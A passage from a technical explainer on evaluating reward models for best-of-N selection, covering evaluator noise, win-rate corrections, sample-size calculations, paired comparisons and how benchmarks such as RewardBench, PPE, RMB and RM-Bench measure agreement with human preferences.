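Alternatively, evaluators can grade every candidate. The developer can then score any reward model by looking up the grade of the candidate it selects. The same grades also give the results for random choice (the pool's average grade) and the oracle selector (the pool's highest grade). Evaluators can also rank the candidates instead of grading them. Following the annotation guide for *ImageReward* (2023), a reward model for generated images, people assessed the prompt, then each image, and finally ranked the images. These rankings made it possible to test how well the model finds the best image and filters out the worst.

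In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), OpenAI's model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts graded all 464 on a scale from 0 to 7. The experts followed a marking scheme for each problem, which listed the steps that earn points, but they could give credit for valid approaches that the scheme did not include. For each problem, two experts graded the same eight of the 16 proofs and settled disagreements by discussion.

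The selector under test, ProofGrader, prompted the language model o3 five times on each proof, with a reference solution and the marking scheme, and took the median score. The proofs it selected from the pools of 16 had an average grade of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the oracle selector. A simpler o3 grader that labelled each proof only as correct or incorrect reached 2.48, because it could not rank the proofs within either group.

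According to the paper, ProofGrader closes 78% of the gap between the simpler version and the oracle. The normalized gain described earlier starts from random choice instead, so it would be lower than 78% if the average proof in the pools had a grade above 2.48, and higher if the average was below 2.48. ProofGrader also had the marking scheme the experts used, which a reward model would not normally have for a new problem. In a separate test by Ma and colleagues, o3's agreement with the experts fell when it received a different marking scheme.

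The researchers used the same grades to evaluate every other selector in the study, including a knockout in which o3 compared proofs two at a time and a full tournament of all 120 pairs per problem. ProofGrader beat both. The researchers could also estimate results for smaller pools without grading anything new, by drawing random subsets of the 16 proofs and averaging over the draws.

This design saves work if a developer plans to test more than about eight selectors. Comparing one selector's choices with a baseline on 29 problems means reading 58 proofs, so eight such comparisons take as much reading as grading all 464. A developer who moves to a better generator needs new outputs and new grades.

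Collecting many grades does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 29 problems. ProofGrader fell short of the oracle by 0.48 points per problem, or about 14 points in total. The whole shortfall could come from two problems on which it chose a worthless proof when a perfect one was available. Averaging over random subsets smooths the curve for smaller pools but does not reduce this uncertainty.

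### What evaluators' mistakes do to the win rate

Suppose that one of the two outputs is truly better and that an evaluator identifies it with probability h. Let w be the selected candidate's true win rate. The evaluator prefers the selected candidate either because it is better and the evaluator is right, or because it is worse and the evaluator is wrong:

observed win rate = hw + (1 − h)(1 − w) = 1/2 + (2h − 1)(w − 1/2)

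Mistakes therefore pull every win rate towards 50%. With four candidates and a fresh draw as the baseline, a perfect reward model has a true win rate of 80%. If h is 0.75, evaluators will report 65%. A reward model with a true win rate of 70% would score 60%. A developer who compared that 60% with the error-free maximum of 80% would conclude that the model had achieved a third of the possible gain over 50%, when it had achieved two thirds.

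We can't observe an evaluator's accuracy, h, directly, but we can estimate it from how often evaluators agree. Two evaluators who make independent mistakes agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = h² + (1 − h)². Rearranging gives 2h − 1 = √(2a − 1). An agreement rate of 75% implies that each evaluator is right about 85% of the time. If each were right only 75% of the time, they would agree on 62.5% of pairs.

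The table applies this to published agreement rates. The last column shows what a perfect reward model would score with four candidates and a fresh draw.

| Task | Agreement between two evaluators | Implied h | Highest observable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 72% | 0.83 | 70% |
| Answers with web sources (Nakano and colleagues) | 73% | 0.84 | 70% |
| Helpfulness of chat answers (Zhou and colleagues) | 70% | 0.82 | 69% |
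| Harmlessness of chat answers (Zhou and colleagues) | 86% | 0.92 | 75% |

Experts also disagree about which summary is better. The researchers who designed the summary task agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, about as often as their labellers did. Their agreement reached about 95% only on comparisons they had discussed.

Zhou and colleagues also report that GPT-4's labels matched human choices 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness, but these figures don't measure agreement between people. For proofs, the closest figure to human agreement comes from a different set of 435 proofs, where two experts' grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. That is a looser standard than choosing the same winner, so the figure can't be converted into a value of h.

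For the best-of-64 system, an agreement rate of 73% lowers the highest possible win rate from 98.5% to about 83%. The observed win rate of 68% then represents 55% of the possible gain over 50%, rather than 37%, and the implied true win rate is about 77%. These corrections are rough because the agreement rate was measured on a mix of comparisons that may have been easier or harder than those in the selection test.

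Majority votes reduce the noise. If h is 0.75, the majority of three independent evaluators is right 84% of the time, and a perfect selector among four candidates scores 71% instead of 65%. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts 78% if mistakes are independent, so the simple model fits their data fairly well.

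Extra votes on the same prompt still tend to be a poor use of a fixed budget. Suppose a selector has a true win rate of 60%, evaluators have h = 0.75, and the budget covers 300 verdicts. One verdict on each of 300 prompts gives an expected lead over 50% of 5 points, with a standard error of 2.9. Three verdicts on each of 100 prompts, decided by majority, give an expected lead of 6.9 points, with a standard error of 5.0. The first plan is therefore more likely to detect that the selector works. The summarization researchers also collected only one label for most comparisons.

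### Close pairs and differences of taste

Using a single value of h treats every pair as equally difficult, but evaluators make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality. Zhou and colleagues had two language models each judge every pair ten times, and used the consistency of their answers to measure how clear-cut the pair was. Human annotators agreed 66% of the time on the least consistent pairs and 79% on the most consistent. For summaries, agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers compared two samples from one generator, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a generated summary with a human-written one.

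Selection tests contain many such difficult pairs, since the selected candidate and a random baseline usually come from the same generator. Comparing two good reward models head-to-head is probably harder still, because both will tend to select good outputs.

Evaluator noise can also reverse a ranking when it affects some models more than others. Suppose that reward model A has a true win rate of 70% but wins and loses by narrow margins, so evaluators are right only 60% of the time. Its observed win rate is 54%. Reward model B has a true win rate of 65%, but its comparisons are clear-cut, so evaluators are right 90% of the time and its observed win rate is 62%. The observed win rates no longer rank the models by how often they select the better output, although for many purposes this reversal is welcome because narrow wins count for less.

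Dropping the prompts on which evaluators disagree makes a win rate look more decisive without improving the reward model. If the true win rate is 80% and three evaluators each pick the better response with probability h = 0.75, the observed win rate is 78% on unanimous prompts, compared with 65% for single verdicts. The unanimous prompts make up only 44% of the total, and in a real study they would mostly be the easy ones.

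The correction for noise also assumes that a true order exists. Stiennon and colleagues give an example where there may not be one. A woman on Reddit worries that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covers more of the post but misstates one of her worries, while the other is accurate but misses the main point. Four labellers chose the first summary and three the second. If they differed because they value coverage and accuracy differently, none of them made a mistake, and the split is the right answer. The observed win rate then needs no correction under Zhang and Ranganath's definition, which allows for disagreement.

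### How many prompts a study needs

Even with perfect evaluators, a win rate from a limited number of prompts is uncertain. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n the number of prompts. Near 50%, the margin is roughly 10 points either way with 100 prompts, 5 points with 400 and 3 points with 1,000. Ties that count as half a win reduce it somewhat. If 40% of verdicts are ties, the margin with 100 prompts falls from 9.8 to 7.6 points.

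The n in this formula is the number of prompts, even if each prompt has several verdicts. Three people's verdicts on the same pair provide information about that pair, but little about how the reward model would do on other prompts. Treating 300 verdicts on 100 prompts as 300 independent results makes the calculated margin of error too small.

Comparing two reward models takes far more data than showing that one of them beats random choice. Suppose a developer tests two models on separate sets of prompts, expects observed win rates of 60% and 65%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of prompts per model is

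n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

At ten minutes per comparison, as in Nakano and colleagues' study, this would take evaluators about 490 hours. If 60% and 65% are instead the true win rates and h is 0.75, the observed rates will be 55% and 57.5%, and the number of prompts needed per model rises to about 6,200.

### Testing two reward models on the same prompts

Most of that cost is avoidable if both reward models select from the same pools and face the same baseline outputs. Prompts on which both selections win, or both lose, then add nothing to the difference between the models. Only prompts on which one wins and the other loses do. Take 400 prompts with these results:

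| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 220 | 40 |
| A loses | 20 | 120 |

A has a win rate of 65% and B has 60%. If these rates came from two separate samples of 400 prompts each, they would be weak evidence that A is better, since the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. In the paired data, the two models' results differ on 60 prompts, and A wins 40 of them. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one in a hundred studies.

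When the two models select the same candidate, evaluators should judge it against the baseline once, and the verdict should count for both models. If separate evaluators judge it for each model and h is 0.75, their verdicts will differ 37.5% of the time, which only adds noise to the comparison between the models.

Showing evaluators the two reward models' selections directly is often simpler. If both models select the same output, the result is a tie and evaluators don't need to compare them. Suppose the models select different outputs on 40% of prompts, and the new model's selection wins 60% of those comparisons. Detecting this advantage with 80% probability takes about 194 comparisons. The developer needs about 485 prompts to get that many, but generating and scoring outputs costs little compared with paying evaluators.

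Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, take the idea further and look for the pairs of outputs on which two reward models disagree most. They sampled 1,000 prompts, collected five outputs for each from different language models and had ten reward models score them all. Because reward models use different scales, they rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the whole dataset. For two reward models A and B and two outputs x and y, the discrepancy is

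| (A's score for x − A's score for y) − (B's score for x − B's score for y) |

For each of the 45 match-ups among the ten reward models, the method keeps the ten output pairs with the largest discrepancy. A judge picks the better output in each pair, and a reward model wins if it agrees with the judge and the other does not. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the wins into a ranking. This takes 450 verdicts, compared with 10,000 for judging every pair of outputs on every prompt.

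To check that the ranking was reliable with fewer verdicts, Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with new prompts and outputs. The rankings stayed nearly the same. They varied much more when ten pairs were chosen at random for each match-up. This is expected from the paired test, because two reward models order most random pairs the same way.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the pairs. To check its verdicts, three researchers independently judged 200 of them, and their majority vote matched Claude's choice on 94.5%, far above the usual agreement between two evaluators. Majority voting explains part of the difference, but the pairs were probably also easier for people to judge than most, because two reward models can disagree strongly when one of them has made an obvious error.

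This way of choosing pairs has some weaknesses. A large discrepancy does not guarantee that the models prefer different outputs. If A scores x above the other output by 0.9 and B does so by 0.1, the discrepancy is 0.8, but neither model can gain a win because both select x. The rescaling also depends on each model's most extreme scores. A single outlier would compress the rest of a model's scores, so they would have little influence on which pairs are selected. The selected pairs would then mostly be those whose outputs the other model scores furthest apart, and that model may well rank them correctly.

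The lowest-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs. The method chose those pairs because the model disagreed with other models on them, so the figure does not measure its agreement on ordinary pairs. To estimate a win rate for ordinary use, a developer should instead take a random sample of the prompts on which two reward models select different candidates, and count the prompts with identical selections as ties.

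## Agreement with human preferences on labelled pairs and lists

Researchers can use the same set of labelled outputs to test any number of reward models. But they measure agreement in several ways, and their labels come from such different sources that the same model can score 62% on one benchmark and 84% on another.

### The metrics on one list

Suppose people have graded the four answers about candle wax from 0 to 3, and that they enjoyed the paragraphs on candle-making after all.

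| Candidate | Human grade | Reward model's score | Reward model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (good advice after three paragraphs on candle-making) | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 (the same advice alone) | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1 ("Try washing it.") | 1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 4 (soak in cold water) | 0 | −0.9 | 4 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred output higher. The four candidate outputs form six pairs. The reward model misorders candidates 2 and 3 but orders the other five pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 83%. Random scores would give 50%. Some benchmarks pair only the best output with each of the others. That leaves three pairs here, including the misordered one, and lowers the accuracy to 67%.

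A language model that compares two outputs may favour whichever it reads first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, therefore has the model judge each pair twice, once in each order, and averages the results, so a model that always picks the first output scores 50%.

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the labelled best output above every other output in the list. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues count each comparison between the best output and a rival as 1 if the reward model gets it right and 0 if it does not. They then multiply these numbers, so a single mistake makes the result for the prompt 0. Candidate 3, the labelled best output, beats candidates 1 and 4 but loses to candidate 2, so the result is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

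With random scores, each of four outputs is equally likely to come top, so the chance level is 25%. For a language model that judges the pairs separately, the chance level is only 12.5%, because it has to guess right on all three pairs to pass a prompt.

Top-k recall is the share of prompts on which the labelled best output is among the reward model's k highest-scoring ones. For k = 1 it is the same as best-of-N accuracy. On this list it is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. The chance level is k/N. The metric suits a reward model used to shortlist outputs for a person or a slower judge.

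Rank correlation compares the two orders as a whole. Spearman's version uses d, the difference between an output's two ranks:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.80

Kendall's version is the share of pairs on which the orders agree minus the share on which they disagree, which gives 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Both versions are 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random scores.

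NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) comes from research on search engines, where errors near the top of the results matter most. In a common version, an output with grade g is worth 2^g − 1, so the four candidates are worth 7, 3, 1 and 0. Each value is divided by the logarithm, to base 2, of the output's position plus one. The sum for the reward model's order is then divided by the sum for the ideal order:

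NDCG = (3/1 + 7/1.58 + 1/2 + 0/2.32) / (7/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 + 0/2.32) = 7.92 / 9.39 = 0.84

If the reward model had swapped the two worst candidates instead of the two best, its NDCG would have been 0.99. Random orders of these four candidates average 0.75, so its actual score of 0.84 is only 0.09 above chance.

| Metric | Result on this list | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, all six pairs | 83% | 50% |
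| Pairwise accuracy, best output against each other one | 67% | 50% |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 0% | 25% |
| Top-2 recall | 100% | 50% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 0 |
| NDCG | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Rank correlation and NDCG need a rank or grade for every output. Most benchmarks for reward models record only which output in a pair or list is best, so their main results are accuracies.

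### What the labels record

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. They assembled 2,985 pairs in which they had a reason to expect one output to be better, and people checked these labels rather than voting on the outputs. Some pairs compare an output from a strong model with one from a weak model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca, an early model with 7 billion parameters. Others compare working code with buggy code, a refusal with a harmful answer, or a reply to the question with a polished reply to a slightly different question.

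The best reward model in the paper scored 89.0 overall. This score is a weighted average of four sections and a group of older test sets with human preference labels, which counts half as much as each section. The same model scored 74.3 on the older test sets.

Averages like this can hide systematic errors. UltraRM-13b scored 54.3% on the safety section, which is close to chance. But it preferred the refusal on only 18% of the pairs with dangerous requests, and it preferred the helpful answer on 94.8% of the pairs with harmless requests that sounded alarming.

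*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark that includes 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, made by 6,120 people in over 121 languages. In Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed generators and votes. Each label therefore records one person's preference between answers to their own prompt.

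The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of these votes, and a combination of several prompted language models reached 68.6%. A rule that always picks the longer answer reached 59.8%, better than five of the 13 trained reward models. Length also accounts for some of the reward models' agreement. Starling-RM-34B agreed with 62.9% of all votes, but with only 39.2% of those in which the shorter answer won.

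In *RMB*, the labels come from GPT-4. For each of about 3,200 prompts from real users, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then rated answers from 14 language models on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues turned the ratings into more than 18,000 pairs, and into lists in which one answer had a higher rating than at least two others. People agreed with roughly three quarters of the labels in a sample. A high score therefore means agreement with GPT-4, an imperfect stand-in for people. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, which may be partly because it is closely related to GPT-4.

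Scores fell by an average of 17.5% from pairs to lists, which appears from the published table to mean percentage points. Part of the fall comes from the lower chance level, which is 50% for pairs and a third or less for lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest for helpfulness, with 83.8% on pairs and 70.5% on lists. For harmlessness, it scored 76.4% on pairs and 51.8% on lists. Zhou and colleagues note that safety policies sometimes lead language models to give neutral verdicts on harmful material.

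Malik and colleagues consider preferences too subjective a target, so the labels in *RewardBench 2* mostly record which answer is correct. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real users' conversations that had not appeared in earlier tests. Outside the Ties subset, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The researchers established the right answer differently in each subset. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores. The last column shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the 2025 leaderboard.

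| Subset | Prompts | Basis for the label | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed on which answer was accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a manual check | 96.7 |
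| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers came from an altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote the items with help from AI | 81.2 |

Correctness sometimes depends on taste. One prompt in the safety subset is a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labelled correct is a refusal. Many users would probably prefer the guide, so a reward model that predicted their preference would be marked wrong.

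*Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, reports an overall score of 85.0, against 84.1 for the Skywork model. Because some subsets have as few as 102 and 160 prompts, the overall score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the difference is too small to show that either is better. The same method with a much larger language model scored 82.9.

All these benchmarks treat one answer as better for everyone who sends the prompt. *UXBench Pro* (2026) objects that they mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training, and neglect differences between users. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) builds those differences into its prompts. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in styles that differed in features such as formality, length and technicality. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each making a different answer the right one.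 In one case, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, and a request for material for a teenagers' safety workshop calls for a long, casual one.

Every answer is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always preferred, for example, the longest answer would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on lists. The best results among 24 reward models were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on lists. Two language models reviewed the items, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a fifth of the data, but nobody voted on the answers. The labels show which style a prompt was designed to call for, and real users who sent that prompt might prefer another answer.

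Zhou and Li also test whether a reward model ranks the four answers in the same order when the prompt is reworded in two other ways. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the best results on pairs, did so 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a large language model that they prompted to rank all four answers at once, had the best results on lists but was consistent only 16% of the time. Consistency does not guarantee quality, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

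### Ties in the labels and in the scores

Benchmarks mostly leave out pairs of equally good outputs. Frick and colleagues exclude tied votes when they compute accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues form pairs only from answers with different ratings. As a result, these benchmarks don't penalize a reward model for strongly and arbitrarily preferring one of two outputs that people consider equal.

The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* tests for such preferences. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The score combines two requirements. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives red 3.0, green 2.6, violet 2.2 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.8. All three right answers score above brown, but violet leads it by only 0.4, which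 is less than the 0.8 spread among the right answers, so the reward model meets only the first requirement. It would meet both if brown scored 1.0.

Ties can also occur in the reward model's own scores, especially when a language model rates outputs on a coarse scale. *RewardBench*, *RMB* and *RMGAP* count a tie as an error because their accuracy formulas require the preferred output to score strictly higher. This probably explains why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rating each answer separately, scored below chance in *RMGAP*, with 43.8% on pairs and 20.0% on lists. Malik and colleagues avoid this penalty by giving partial credit for tied ratings.

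### Why one reward model gets such different scores

Researchers often report results on several benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses PPE, *RMB* and *RewardBench 2*, among others. A model's results can differ widely between benchmarks, as they do for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024). According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a version of this model led the *RewardBench* leaderboard when it was released.

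| Test | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, votes on pairs | 62.4% | 50% |
| *RMGAP*, pairs | 64.7% | 50% |
| *RMGAP*, lists of four | 42.1% | 25% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness pairs | 78.1% | 50% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness pairs | 75.9% | 50% |
| *RewardBench 2*, mostly lists of four | 73.1% | about 25% |

Malik and colleagues found a similar spread when they ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks. They had made three of these worse on purpose by training them on reversed preferences. The other 14 agreed with 59.5% to 63.5% of PPE's votes, but scored 76.2% to 89.3% on *RewardBench*.

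Label noise explains much of the difference, because voters' mistakes pull agreement towards 50%, as they do win rates. If voters choose the better output 75% of the time, a perfect reward model agrees with 75% of their votes, and one that is right on 80% of pairs agrees with 65%. This also helps explain why the 14 models' scores span only four points on PPE but 13 on *RewardBench*. PPE's size partly makes up for the narrow range, since the margin of error with 16,000 votes is less than one point.

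Reward models can score above the 60% to 70% accuracy that Lambert and colleagues give as the limit on older preference data because of disagreement between annotators. If two annotators agree 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, each is right about 82% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match that share of the labels. Several models in their results average around 75% on the older test sets, although some reward models had trained on data from the same sources.

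The quality gap between the paired answers also matters. Frick and colleagues chose 20 popular generators that did well on Chatbot Arena, so many of PPE's pairs contain two good answers. *RewardBench* includes pairs in which one answer was rated 10 and the other 1. Zhou and colleagues took a middle course by excluding pairs whose ratings differed by 2.5 points or more.

Malik and colleagues discarded around 30% of the items in the factuality subset of *RewardBench 2* because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about them. This filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes items that are hard for language models, which helps reward models built from them.

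To see how these causes combine, suppose a reward model and a group of voters make their mistakes independently and have these invented accuracies.

| | Close pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the better output | 70% | 95% |
| Voter picks the better output | 65% | 90% |
| Reward model agrees with the voter | 56% | 86% |

If 65% of the pairs are close, the reward model agrees with 66.5% of the votes. The same model would score 79% if experts corrected every label, and 85% if they also removed close pairs until only 40% of the remaining pairs were close.

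The format can have an equally large effect. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge with 8 billion parameters scored 76.9 on *RewardBench* and 54.4 on five subsets of *RewardBench 2*, a difference of 22.5 points. But random guessing would score 50 on *RewardBench* and only 25 on those subsets. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the results are 54% and 39%, which leaves a difference of about 15 points due to harder items.

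PPE's votes and *RewardBench* both score broken reward models low, but they are much less consistent in how they rank the working ones. Across Malik and colleagues' 17 models, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.94, but most of that comes from the three spoiled models, which are far below the rest on both benchmarks. Among the other 14, the published scores have a correlation of only about 0.26.

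### Which generators wrote the outputs

Best-of-N selection compares outputs from one generator, whereas most labelled pairs come from two. If the better answer in a benchmark usually comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from Alpaca, a reward model can score well by recognising GPT-4 Turbo's style, which doesn't help it choose between outputs from the same generator.

*RewardBench* is vulnerable to this problem. According to Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, the researchers sampled or hand-picked the outputs from different models. Most of the leading reward models scored above 95% on the easier chat section, where many pairs contain one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model could score well by distinguishing human writing from machine writing.

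PPE's data show that ranking generators is a separate skill from judging individual answers. Frick and colleagues used each reward model's choices to rank the 20 generators and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest figure of all, yet its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human one. Each generator appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so errors on single pairs largely cancel out. The rule that picks the longer answer agreed with more individual votes, 59.8%, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34. It consistently favours generators that write long answers, so its errors do not cancel out.

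In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to stop reward models from using authorship as a clue to the right answer. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer to most of their 1,327 prompts. In one example, the correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it scored a longer version of the wrong sentence 4.66.

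To measure this weakness, the researchers prepared three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine results per prompt. In the hardest three comparisons, the right answer is plainer and the wrong one is longer or more heavily formatted. Even leading reward models averaged 46.6% on these, which is worse than guessing. The best average over all nine comparisons was 70.1% in 2024 and had risen to 92.8% by June 2026, according to *Skill-RM*.

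A second part of PPE resembles selection even more closely. For each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, a single generator wrote all 32 answers, and each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. Athene-RM-70B chose correctly 69% of the time. Always picking the longer answer was right 46% of the time, down from almost 60% on the votes. Length was no longer a useful guide, but the drop could be due to the correctness labels, the single-generator pairs, or both.

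Mixing generators does little harm if each of them writes both right and wrong answers. Malik and colleagues built some versions of their factuality subset with all four answers from the same generator, and others with answers drawn at random from several. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. The problem in a set like *RewardBench* is therefore mainly that the generator's identity predicts the label, rather than that two generators wrote each pair.

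A mixed set can still favour some reward models over others. When Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight generators to 977 prompts, the reward models ranked answers slightly higher if they came from the language model they were built on or from related models. If one generator wrote all the candidates, this bias would raise all their scores and mostly leave the choice unchanged. On a benchmark with several generators, it can raise or lower a reward model's ranking, depending on whether related models wrote more of the right answers or the wrong ones.

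How the wrong answers were produced also matters. Many wrong answers in *RM-Bench* and *RewardBench 2* contain errors that the researchers instructed a generator to make. Malik and colleagues found that factuality was hardest when all the wrong answers contained only natural mistakes, which suggests that reward models are good at spotting planted ones. Because the mistakes in a candidate pool are natural, a developer choosing a reward model for selection would learn most from labelled outputs that the intended generator wrote without being told to make mistakes.

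## Why agreement on pairs does not fix the quality of selection

A reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy can select worse outputs than one with 75%, because selection depends on which pairs the model gets wrong as well as on how many.

Accuracy determines the quality of selection only when it is perfect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N selection. Such a model puts every candidate pool in the true order, so it selects the best output from each pool, and no other reward model can do better on average. The argument fails as soon as the model misorders some pairs, because we cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether those errors affect the top of the pool.

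The calculations below assume that no outputs tie, that the labels contain no noise, and that accuracy is measured on pairs of outputs sampled independently from one generator. Each selected output is compared with a fresh sample from that generator, so the win rate equals the selected output's average percentile among the generator's outputs.

### Two candidates

With N = 2, the pool is a single pair, and the reward model selects the better output whenever it orders that pair correctly. The better of two random outputs beats a fresh draw two times in three, and the worse one beats it one time in three. If the model's errors are unrelated to the gap in quality, a model with accuracy a therefore has

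win rate = a × 2/3 + (1 − a) × 1/3 = (1 + a)/3

An accuracy of 75% gives a win rate of 58%. Random scores give 50%, and perfect ones give 67%.

Errors usually do depend on the gap, since close pairs are harder to order. Each mistake lowers the selected candidate's percentile by the distance between the two outputs, so the general formula for two candidates is

win rate = 2/3 − (share of pairs misordered) × (average percentile gap in those pairs)

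Two random outputs are 33 percentile points apart on average. If the misordered pairs are typical, an error rate of 25% lowers the selected output's average percentile by 0.25 × 33, or about 8 points, which again gives 58%.

A reward model could instead put every output in the correct quarter of the ranking but reverse the order within each quarter. Two random outputs fall in the same quarter 25% of the time, so its accuracy is also 75%. But the outputs it misorders are only 8 points apart on average. Across all pairs, its errors lower the selected output by an average of 2 points, and its win rate is 65%.

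The opposite case is a reward model that ranks everything correctly except that it moves the worst 14.6% of outputs to the top. It misorders every pair with one output from that group and one from outside it, which is again 25% of all pairs. The two outputs in these pairs are 50 points apart on average, so the win rate drops to 54%.

### Scores with normally distributed errors

Larger pools require an assumption about how scores relate to quality. A convenient one is that quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is then ρ times the quality plus random noise, with the same spread of noise at every level of quality.

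For two outputs, the difference in quality and the difference in score also have correlation ρ. Accuracy is the probability that these differences have the same sign, which a classical result for normal variables gives as

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.5 means an accuracy of 67%, and a correlation of 0.71 means 75%.

To find the win rate, let M be the selected candidate's score, which is the largest of N independent standard normal values. Given M, the candidate's quality has mean ρM and variance 1 − ρ². A fresh draw's quality has mean 0 and variance 1. The difference between the two has mean ρM and variance 2 − ρ², so the candidate wins with probability Φ(ρM / √(2 − ρ²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The win rate is the average of this probability over the possible values of M:

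win rate = mean of Φ(ρM / √(2 − ρ²))

| Accuracy | Correlation | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 55% | 59% | 65% |
| 67% | 0.50 | 58% | 65% | 74% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 62% | 71% | 83% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 67% | 80% | 94% |

With 16 candidates, even a mediocre reward model does well, and its win rate is higher than its accuracy. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.71, the selected candidate's quality is about 1.25 standard deviations above average, and most fresh draws are well below that. Under this assumption, the win rate always rises with accuracy and with the number of candidates.

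### When the worst outputs score highest

Both conclusions fail for a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly, except that it puts the worst 5%, in random order, above all the others. Those outputs might use a trick that the model has wrongly learned to reward.

Its accuracy is high, at 90.4%. A random pair contains exactly one of the bad outputs with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, and the model misorders all such pairs. Both outputs are bad in 0.25% of pairs, and it misorders half of those, which brings the total error rate to 9.6%.

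Its selections depend on whether the pool contains a bad output. With probability 0.95^N there is none, and the model selects the best of N outputs from the top 95%, whose average percentile is 0.05 + 0.95 × N/(N + 1). Otherwise it selects a bad output, whose average percentile is 0.025. Therefore

win rate = 0.95^N × (0.05 + 0.95 × N/(N + 1)) + (1 − 0.95^N) × 0.025

For N = 4, this is 0.815 × 0.81 + 0.185 × 0.025, or 66%. The last column of the table gives the win rate of a reward model with the same accuracy but normally distributed errors.

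| Candidates (N) | Pools with a bad output | Win rate | Win rate with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 66% | 79% |
| 16 | 56% | 43% | 93% |
| 64 | 96% | 6% | 98% |

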